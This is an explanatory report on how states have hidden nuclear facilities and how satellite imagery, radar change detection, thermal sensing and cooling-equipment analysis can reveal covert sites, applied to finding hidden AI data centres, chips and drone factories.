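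North Korea put its enrichment plant inside Yongbyon, a complex that foreign analysts already watched closely. In November 2010 its officials took three visitors from Stanford University there, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker reports seeing a newly finished plant with 2,000 centrifuges at the site where North Korea had made reactor fuel. *What I Found in North Korea* explains that the builders had torn down the old fuel-rod facility to make room for the centrifuge hall. They started around April 2009, when North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors.

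North Korea had announced that it was pursuing enrichment, but few people took this seriously. *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) records an official telling the visitors, "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009." Hecker had long thought that an enrichment programme existed, but he wrote in *What I found in Yongbyon and Why It Matters* (2011) that the number of centrifuges and the ultramodern control room stunned him. So the disguise had mainly hidden how far the programme had got. North Korea built this large plant in about a year and a half, which suggests that it had first made and tested centrifuges somewhere else.

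North Korea planned to disclose its uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but staff there let the secret slip early. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that they told Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy who visited before the disclosure, about the plant, and that foreign ministry officials in Pyongyang were surprised he knew.

### Underground

Burying a plant hides what is inside it better than it hides the construction work. A large excavation produces spoil, roads and entrances that a satellite can photograph, so the state may still need a cover story for the digging.

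At Dimona, Israel built a secret six-storey reprocessing plant beneath a site whose purpose it had already explained, and completed it by 1965. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call this a secret within a secret. American scientists visited eight times between 1961 and 1969. Before each visit, the staff spent weeks concealing the underground plant and camouflaging other equipment to support the story that the site was a research and training centre. The director told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France. Israel never returned any, and reprocessed the reactor core every six months.

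The American visitors to Dimona looked for indirect signs, such as radioactive waste or unusually frequent changes of fuel, but found none. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a report from Israeli sources that the site had a reprocessing plant or would soon complete one. The team that visited about six weeks later still stated flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. Weeks later, just before the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

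The public learned what the plant looked like in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. But American officials had suspected a reprocessing plant from the beginning. In December 1960, a committee of American nuclear intelligence experts wrote that the project would include one (Burr and Cohen, 2024, *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*). The question remained unsettled in later estimates until the end of the decade. Israel's deception therefore only had to keep visitors from confirming what American officials already suspected.

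Iran built large underground halls for centrifuges at Natanz. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the site and said the government was presenting it as a project against desertification. Iran replied that its agreement with the IAEA did not yet oblige it to report the plant, because it had not brought in any nuclear material. But Iran had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. It renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

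After Natanz became public, Iran began a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, on a military base near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. They also pointed to its size. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. The mountain gave the plant better protection from bombs than from discovery, and Iran was still tunnelling in 2026.

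### What the disguises left exposed

Purchases left some of the earliest traces. Israel needed 20 tons of heavy water for its reactor and bought it from a Norwegian company, which arranged shipment from Britain. Norway's foreign ministry mentioned the sale to an American atomic energy official in June 1959, more than a year before the American embassy in Israel heard of the reactor. Top State Department officials and the CIA did not see the memorandum about the sale until December 1960.

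Iraq took more care with its calutron magnets. It had a European foundry cast the large iron cores in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. The customer for the castings was the State Electric Establishment. This worked because a block of iron can serve many purposes. The equipment for Iraq's separate centrifuge programme was more revealing, because some machines came with fittings designed specifically for centrifuge parts. UN inspectors wrote that these fittings removed "most doubt as to the intended uses", and that the middlemen certainly knew who the customer was.

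Iraqi nuclear scientists told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion as a way to enrich uranium, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. They preferred the calutron, which was widely considered obsolete but needs only parts available to any research laboratory.

**Security** forces a harder choice between protecting a site and hiding it, because missile batteries and several rings of fencing make a civilian factory look suspicious. Iraq therefore left these out at Tarmiya, but it closed the surrounding area as a military zone. Al Kibar had no visible air defences either, which helped to hide it but also made it easy to bomb. Workers' behaviour may also reveal that a site is important. After an American aircraft happened to hit Tarmiya's largest building with a few rockets, reconnaissance showed hundreds of workers hurrying to remove equipment. American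 planners concluded that the building was important and had it destroyed.

**Emissions** gave inspectors their most specific evidence. Uranium particles can survive demolition and fresh paint, and a laboratory can tell whether the uranium has been processed or enriched. Such particles undermined the official accounts of Al Kibar and Kalaye Electric. AI-directed hardware leaves nothing comparable. A data centre gives off heat, but the heat is the same whether it is training software for a weapon or a shopping assistant.

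Insiders, who knew what the sites were for, provided the decisive lead more often than any physical trace did. During the first inspection of Iraq in 1991, a man fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge enrichment project. His account let inspectors make sense of what they had seen at Tarmiya. Israeli sources reported the plant under Dimona, and somebody inside Iran presumably told the opposition about Natanz.

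Physical evidence was most useful once analysts knew from such a lead where to look. Anyone who got close could see the dome at Dimona and the transformers at Tarmiya, but somebody still had to question whether the official explanations accounted for them.

### Two properties that make disguise easier

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some weapons by agreement but not others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so they argue that the label "dual-use" explains little by itself and that two other properties matter more.

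Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things:

- whether the two versions look alike
- whether they go through the same development and production
- whether their owners deploy them in the same way
- how quickly somebody could convert one into the other

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. An inspector has to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look is more dangerous for the host when integration is high, because the inspector may learn about other weapons or trade secrets.

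| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied forms of checking | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on states' own intelligence or limited inspection | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies, some twice because their properties changed over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and only one, biological weapons, led to an agreement. The Soviet Union secretly broke that convention, which has no verification provisions.

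The theory is about agreements, but it also helps to explain the disguises. Nuclear technology has few uses, and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. A secret military reactor is therefore much easier to pass off as a research reactor than as a textile plant. The most durable cover is usually the civilian facility that most resembles the secret one, provided the country has a believable reason to own it.

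Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1962 American intelligence could not reliably separate the Soviet space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could, because the Soviet Union had put its missiles in silos and its space rockets had grown larger. Vaynman and Volpe count military and civilian drones as distinguishable until 2006, after which cheap commercial models made them harder to separate.

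### Chips, data centres and drone factories

Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They add that most of the technologies they excluded would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated. "Indistinguishable" describes AI chips very well, because the same chip can train a translation program or a targeting system, and converting it takes only as long as loading different software.

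AI chips fit the second description less well. Many industries use them, but they are expensive and come from very few manufacturers, and in the theory a high cost points towards lower integration. This is partly why analysts can trace most of them to an owner. Vaynman and Volpe also argue that states would gain little from limiting such components. Several groups have since proposed international limits on AI chips, so this assumption no longer looks safe.

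A data centre is fairly easy to recognise, so a state would do best to disguise a secret one as a commercial data centre rather than as another kind of plant. It could rent out part of the building to real customers, much as Iraq did real research at Tuwaitha. Observers expect a data centre to draw a lot of power, so the heavy electrical load that exposed Tarmiya would not by itself raise suspicion. They could still tell from the power use that the building exists and roughly how much computing it holds, but not whose software is running.

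Vaynman and Volpe use drone factories as an example of both problems. If an agreement banned armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian factories to check that none was secretly making them. The inspectors might learn how many military drones the country could produce in wartime, which buildings to bomb, and how its companies design their power systems. A government could refuse such visits for honest reasons, so a refusal would prove little.

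If a factory that makes only civilian drones produces 100,000 a year and sells 20,000, the state has to account for the other 80,000. It could hide a small surplus in inflated export figures or sales to its own agencies, but hiding most of a factory's output for twenty years would require many false records that agree with one another. Armed drones also need explosives. Munitions plants and depots look different from electronics factories because safety rules require thick walls and wide gaps between buildings. A state could avoid giving this clue by storing the drones unarmed and fitting the weapons at existing ammunition depots shortly before use.

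Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", since the signs of military use will lie deep in source code that no government wants to show a rival. This is a prediction from their theory, and their evidence ends in 2020. It is more convincing for software than for hardware, because chips and factories at least leave purchase records.

They suggest that states might do better to regulate what others do with such technology than what they possess. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. That drawback is serious for a rival worried about a hidden drone force, since the first prohibited act it observes could be an attack.

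## What satellites see and what they miss

A state that wants to find a rival's hidden drone force before that force attacks cannot just wait for a defector, but it can use satellites to view the rival's whole territory without permission. Companies now sell images that once only a superpower could take. These images are far more useful to someone who already knows where to look.

### Light, radar and heat

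Most satellite images are optical, meaning that the sensor records reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. An image's resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counts anything finer than one metre as high resolution. At that level, an analyst can pick out the buildings, fences, entrances, roads and vehicles of an industrial site. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that around 2010 the best images most outsiders could afford were close to one metre, which showed an aircraft on a runway but not its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better, which is sharp enough to show people.

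Sharper images cover less ground, because halving the side of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels an area needs, and the sharpest cameras photograph only a narrow strip at each pass. The revisit time is how long a satellite or fleet takes to get another chance to photograph the same place. Turkey's Göktürk-1, for example, has a resolution of 0.7 metres and passes over Turkish territory roughly every two days (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The American company Planet Labs favours coverage over sharpness. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that its more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. The pixels in these daily images are about three metres across. Korda writes that some fleets can now image the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres, but this probably means that they can photograph any place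 on request, not that they record everywhere each day.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes from many points along the satellite's path to produce images as sharp as a much longer antenna would. The best commercial systems, including one owned by the United Arab Emirates, reach a resolution of 25 centimetres.

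Radar can also detect changes too small to see in any photograph. The satellite measures each echo's phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. For a target at distance *R* and a wavelength λ,

phase = 4π*R* / λ.

Many imaging radars use a wavelength of about three centimetres, so moving the target by only 1.5 centimetres shifts the phase by a full cycle. Coherent change detection compares the phases in two radar images taken from the same path. The phases match where the ground is undisturbed, but not where lorries have churned up gravel. In an example from Korda, the optical image shows only that a road leads into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something disturbed the road between two dates.

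The method is so sensitive that it can also pick up changes caused by rain and wind. ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites, reports that images taken four or five days apart often contain many changes caused by weather. More frequent passes reduce this effect. Shadows are also a problem because they look as dark as real changes.

Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they can help show whether a plant is running. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment with images from the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite, which the British company Satellite Vu launched in 2023. The researchers compared these images with optical images and other public evidence, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again.

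Resolution matters even more for heat than for light. The free thermal images from America's Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across. A roof 20 metres square that is 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings fills 4% of such a pixel and raises its average temperature by only about 0.4 degrees. Sunlight on a patch of bare ground could do the same. The roof would fill about 33 pixels if each were 3.5 metres across.

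None of these sensors can see through a mountain. Imaging radar barely penetrates rock, and heat passes through it extremely slowly. Heat takes roughly *d*² / κ to travel a distance *d* by conduction, where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about one millionth of a square metre per second for rock. For 100 metres of rock, that is 10 billion seconds, or about 300 years. Satellites could therefore detect a buried workshop's heat only where air or water carries it outside.

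| Sensor | What it shows of a building | What it shows of a tunnel | What it shows of a heat source | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Size, layout, vehicles, stages of construction | Entrances, roads, heaps of excavated rock | Cooling equipment, steam, melted snow | Cloud and darkness |
| Radar | Outline, new structures | Fresh tracks and disturbed ground near the entrance | Nothing directly | Weather and shadows can look like activity |
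| Thermal | Warm roofs | Warm air or water coming out | Whether it is running | Coarse images, few satellites |

### Watching a site and searching a country

Watching a site is cheap once observers know where it is. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the low end, an image covering 25 square kilometres costs $375, and one every week for a year costs $19,500, which a newspaper or a university could afford.

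Searching a whole country costs far more. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one high-resolution pass over a country that size would cost about $144 million at the same price per square kilometre, and monthly passes would cost $1.7 billion a year. A large state would mostly use its own satellites, but it also needs them to watch armies, ports and missile bases.

Analysts then have to review the images. Stanford HAI estimates that a human analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution imagery a day. At that rate, reviewing 9.6 million square kilometres once would take 96,000 working days, or a year's work for about 400 people.

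Coarser images are cheaper and quicker to search. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide images with 10-metre pixels free of charge, and Planet's daily images lie in between. Simple arithmetic shows what an observer gives up by using them:

| | Sentinel-2 (10 m) | Planet daily (3 m) | High resolution (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one pass over 9.6 million km² | Free | By subscription | About $144 million |
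| Pixels in that pass | 96 billion | 1.1 trillion | 38 trillion |
| Pixels on a factory roof, 100 × 50 m | 50 | About 560 | 20,000 |
| Pixels on a tunnel entrance, 8 × 8 m | Less than 1 | About 7 | 256 |
| Pixels on a lorry, 10 × 2.5 m | Less than 1 | About 3 | 100 |
| Pixels on a drone, 2 × 2 m | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 16 |

A new factory stands out even in the free images, but a parked drone appears only in the sharpest ones. An observer can therefore use coarse images to find places where the ground has changed and buy sharp images only of those. If the observer flagged 10,000 places of 25 square kilometres each, the sharp images would cost $3.75 million instead of $144 million, and about ten analysts could review them in a year. Most of the flagged places would be farms, mines and housing estates.

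The drawback of this saving is that the first stage finds only work that alters the ground, so a new production line inside an existing car factory would never reach the second stage. The Federation of American Scientists similarly judges that optical imagery is good for following the construction of data centres but poorly suited to finding them from scratch.

Software can do much of the first stage. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that automated systems had long been able to pick out simple objects such as ships, aircraft and railway wagons. It said none could tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the signs are subtle, differ from site to site and are often deliberately hidden. AI models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may already be out of date.

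More recent public work has focused on detecting change. In March 2026, researchers at South Korea's POSTECH university published an algorithm that finds small changes in radar images, such as a moved vehicle or shipping container, without labelled examples to learn from. During the 2026 war with Iran, the investigative group Bellingcat used a tool based on free European radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, as CJR reports. These systems look for a kind of change specified in advance. They do not show that software can search a whole country and recognise a new type of secret site. Intelligence agencies may have better tools, but they do not publish the results.

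### India's nuclear tests and China's missile silos

In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, the site in the Rajasthan desert where India had carried out its first test in 1974. The American ambassador showed one of the images to an Indian official as a warning. This led India to put the test off, but it also showed India what the satellites could see.

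In May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices at Pokhran over three days. The US government learned of the first tests from the Indian prime minister's public announcement. Indian army engineers had done much of the preparation at night and returned their vehicles to the usual places by morning, so daytime images showed little change. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led an inquiry for the CIA, found, among other failings, that the United States was collecting more satellite imagery than its analysts could examine.

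The site at Pokhran was already known, so the failure was in monitoring it. The case is only weak evidence that a state could hide a programme for decades, because India had dug some of the shafts in the early 1980s and needed to conceal only a few weeks of work. A state building drone factories or tunnels would have to keep up the same discipline for years, on sites that would grow too large to put back in order each morning.

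China's missile silos are a better test of search, because nobody had publicly identified the sites beforehand. For decades China had kept only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. In January 2019 Hans Kristensen, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, reported finding a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. He had matched details in a short video of a military exercise, shown on Chinese state television, to commercial satellite images. The area contained new types of silo, which the builders had covered with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter.

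The domes protected the silos from the desert weather and hid their details from satellites, but they were also easy to recognise. Within a single month in 2021, Korda and other researchers used them to find three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos, more than double the number Russia operated.

The video made the search manageable. At Stanford HAI's rate, one analyst can review 1,000 square kilometres in ten days, but 400 analysts could not search all of China twice in a year. After the first discovery, the other searchers also knew what shape to look for. Korda reports that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds. It may well have known about the silos already, so the public discoveries do not show how long China had kept them secret from Washington.

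A silo field is also unusually easy to spot, because it consists of many identical structures spaced far apart in open desert. A state that stored the same number of drones in ordinary warehouses near a city would create no such pattern. Even in China's case, the satellite images showed the fields' capacity but not how many missiles were in them.

### A known mountain with unknown contents

Pickaxe Mountain, in central Iran, is little more than a mile from the enrichment plant at Natanz. *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, notes that Tehran has described the site as a centrifuge factory since 2021. Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is also building an undeclared enrichment plant there. Because Iran has acknowledged the site, analysts know where to point their satellites,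 and the dispute is about what the site is for.

They have learned a good deal about the outside. In *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*, which uses another name for the mountain, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the halls lie deeper than those at Fordow. It judged from the likely floor space that Iran could secretly install a few thousand advanced centrifuges inside. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and found that Iran had built a security wall around the entire site and extended two of the tunnel entrances between those dates.

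*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time in the site's history. The study combined six years of radar change detection with similar data from Sentinel-2 and recent high-resolution images from two companies (Financial News, 2026). The images showed workers raising and strengthening the tunnel entrances, paving roads, and flattening and removing excavated rock.

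Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. The CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute this, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). A covered lorry carrying centrifuges looks much like one carrying cement. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

Excavated rock gives a rough idea of a tunnel's size. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap of 300,000 cubic metres would imply about 200,000 cubic metres of tunnels, or about three kilometres of tunnel eight metres wide and eight metres high. An analyst could estimate from this how many machines would fit inside, but not whether any were there. The estimate becomes less reliable once the builders flatten the heaps and cart rock away, as they did at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026.

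### Behjatabad

In November 2026 analysts drew attention to another underground site, near Behjatabad. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security places it exactly midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, about 62 kilometres from each. The institute dates the first visible building work to December 2025. A new road appeared by January, an eastern tunnel by April and a western one about two months later. Images from 24 November showed checkpoints, a perimeter wall, at least four active tunnel entrances and what looked like an explosives store.

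In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026), an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, credits a Twitter user with first identifying the site. Lair dates the start of construction to January 2026. Work went on for about ten or eleven months before outsiders discussed it publicly. The finished site will cover an estimated 19 square miles (49 square kilometres). At Stanford HAI's rate, one analyst could review an area that size in half a day, but would need nearly 70 years to review all of Iran.

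Once Lair knew the location, he could reconstruct much of the site's history from Planet's daily images. The builders first dug tunnels on the western face but abandoned them within months. Lair suspects they had met unsuitable ground, because the rock from those tunnels was red, while the rock from the tunnels still under construction was grey and gold. Using public elevation maps, he estimated that the new tunnels could lie 150 to 200 metres below the surface, or deeper, compared with about 80 to 100 metres for the plant at Fordow.

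This detail has not settled what the site is for. Lair guesses that it is a missile base for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, because its location and tunnel entrances resemble those of other Iranian missile bases. He expects the builders to eventually add garages and the buildings where crews check missiles before launch. If they finish without adding these, he writes, analysts will have to reconsider.

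The Institute for Science and International Security leaves the question more open. Cook reports that it considers the site's purpose unclear, and quotes it as saying that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out". However, ynet's *נבנה במהירות מחשידה* (2026) reports the institute's assessment that the site is at least for missiles or other weapons, and might also serve the nuclear programme.

Both sides see the same tunnels and unusually fast construction, but they disagree about how much weight to give the site's resemblance to known missile bases relative to its position between two nuclear sites. More images of tunnel entrances will not resolve this. Lair's test is more useful because it depends on something on the surface that a missile base would probably need and a satellite could photograph.

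An underground store of AI-directed vehicles would be harder to identify from its surface buildings than a missile base. Analysts have studied missile bases for decades and know which buildings usually go with them. Nobody has similar knowledge of drone bases, which might need only a road, a wide door, electricity for charging and somewhere for the guards to sleep. An analyst who saw these might well mistake the site for an ordinary depot or a missile base.

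### Limits on commercial images

Korda, Lair and most other public analysts depend on images from private companies. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the American government showed how quickly it could restrict these images.

CJR reports that on 6 March Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April Planet announced it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so. Planet applied the rule to images taken since about 9 March, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Its competitor Vantor also limited access, but attributed this to its own policies.

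Planet reopened its Middle East archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But limits were in force in November across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to a New York Times report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). It is unclear whether these limits were new or some of the earlier ones had never ended. Washington said it feared that Iran could use the images to target American troops (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026). Critics suspected that the government also wanted to hide embarrassing damage. Lair told CJR that a two-week delay would be enough to solve the targeting problem.

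Since 1992, American satellite operators have needed a licence that lets the US government block images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power. In 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution.

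That would not work today, because too many other countries have satellites. In May 2026 the Washington Post counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites in the Gulf. Kelevitch describes how the Post's reporters located 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images. Sentinel-2's ten-metre pixels were good enough because the reporters already knew where to look. They would have been much less help in finding a small site that nobody had reported.

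Government satellites are not subject to these limits, so a rival with its own fleet loses little. Smaller states, journalists and researchers lose more, though for a programme lasting decades a delay matters less than a permanent gap. According to the institute, the Behjatabad tunnels appeared in April and June 2026, when Planet was withholding its images of Iran, which may have delayed the tunnels' discovery. But Planet kept taking images every day, and Lair was later able to use them to follow the construction.

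Some limits on commercial satellite images have lasted for decades. An American law passed in 1996 barred companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers, which in practice limited resolution to two metres until 2020. At that resolution, an analyst can see a new factory or a heap of excavated rock, but usually cannot tell what kind of vehicle is parked outside.

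## Finding hidden data centres and missing chips

A large data centre is easier to recognise from above than a drone store because it has to get rid of so much heat. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that releases it normally stands outdoors. Analysts can therefore use the cooling equipment to estimate the power supply, and the power supply to estimate the number of chips. They can also trace the chips through sales, because a few companies make nearly all of them and somebody usually keeps a record of the sale.

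### From chips to heat

Suppose a state fills a building with 100,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 10 megawatts (MW) for every 10,000 of them, or one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server. The computers then need 100 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add to this. Engineers express the total as a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, which is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the ratio at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. The whole site would therefore need

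100,000 × 1 kW × (1.2 to 1.4) = 120 to 140 MW,

or about 130 MW. This may be a little low. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 AI chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, which comes to 150 MW per 100,000 chips.

A 130 MW data centre would use electricity on the same scale as heavy industry. The substation at Tarmiya, Iraq's disguised uranium plant, had a capacity of 175 MW. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so 130 MW could run a small one making 80,000 tonnes a year. Some American cryptocurrency mines can draw 500 MW. Based on Epoch AI's figures for national electricity supply, 130 MW is about 0.4% of Britain's, 0.02% of America's and 0.01% of China's. National statistics would not reveal such a site, but its substation and power lines might.

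Newer chips change the calculation. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres, and its *Huawei Horinger* gives both figures for a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. The last column below scales each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents and multiplies by 1.3, the typical ratio of site power to computer power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

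| Site | Chips | Power of the computers | H100-equivalents | Site power per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 111 MW |
| Stargate, Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 105 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 165 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 273 MW |

For the same computing power, the best chips of 2026 need somewhat less electricity than H100s, while Huawei's need about twice as much as H100s. A state that had to rely on Huawei's chips would therefore have to build roughly two and a half times as much cooling equipment as one with the chips in Colossus 2. American export controls, which keep the best chips from China, probably also make large Chinese data centres easier to find.

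AI chips also concentrate their heat in a small space. One of Nvidia's server cabinets holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry heat away that fast, so a liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it outside. There, a cooling tower evaporates some of the water or an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 130 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would lose about 54 litres of water a second, or 4,700 cubic metres a day.

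Thermal satellites can record this heat directly, as they did at two data centres whose locations were already known. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released an image with 3.5-metre pixels of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which the warm cooling systems and substations stand out. Even a modest site can warm its surroundings. Journalists published by the Pulitzer Center examined 25 years of satellite images of Pando, a town of 30,000 in Uruguay, and found that the state telecoms company's data centre had created its own patch of higher temperatures.

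### From cooling equipment back to chips

Large warehouses and data centres can look alike from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse is more likely to have lorries and loading bays around its edges. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group concentrates on cooling because it is a good guide to power, which in turn indicates computing capacity and cost (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

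Once analysts have identified the cooling units, they count them and measure the fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It then calculates

power of the computers = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting instead of the computers. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the flow of water through the towers, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

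Most estimates are less precise than this. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch AI had used the same reference data to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

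The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was impossible for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

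To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the power the computers draw by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and networking. It often has to guess which chips are inside from what the owner has recently bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of computing power. At the ratios in the table above, computers drawing 100 MW could provide about 118,000 H100-equivalents with the chips in Colossus 2, but only 48,000 with those at Horinger.

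In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 it covered 96 sites in several countries, and Epoch AI estimated their share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The computers at these sites have a combined power capacity of 15.1 GW, and the sites as a whole have 19.6 GW. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

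This is fast progress, but it provides little information about hidden sites. Epoch AI mostly starts with news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then turns to images. For example, its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret programme would make no such announcement. The database also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, so the other 54% is not made up of hidden sites. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

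### What photographs added at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested how useful satellite images were on two announced sites. In October 2024 Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, said it had broken ground in Ajman on the region's largest data centre, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth, so the claim was true. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

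The earliest image is the most relevant to a secret site. It dates from May 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst could have seen the construction but couldn't have known it was for a data centre, because the cooling equipment and substation that identify one usually arrive after the roof and outer walls.

Substations gave a much more precise estimate of the electricity supply to xAI's Memphis data centre than cooling equipment did. The local utility had said that a substation north-west of the data centre would supply 150 MW. A later image showed another of about the same size to the south-east, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's statements confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW.

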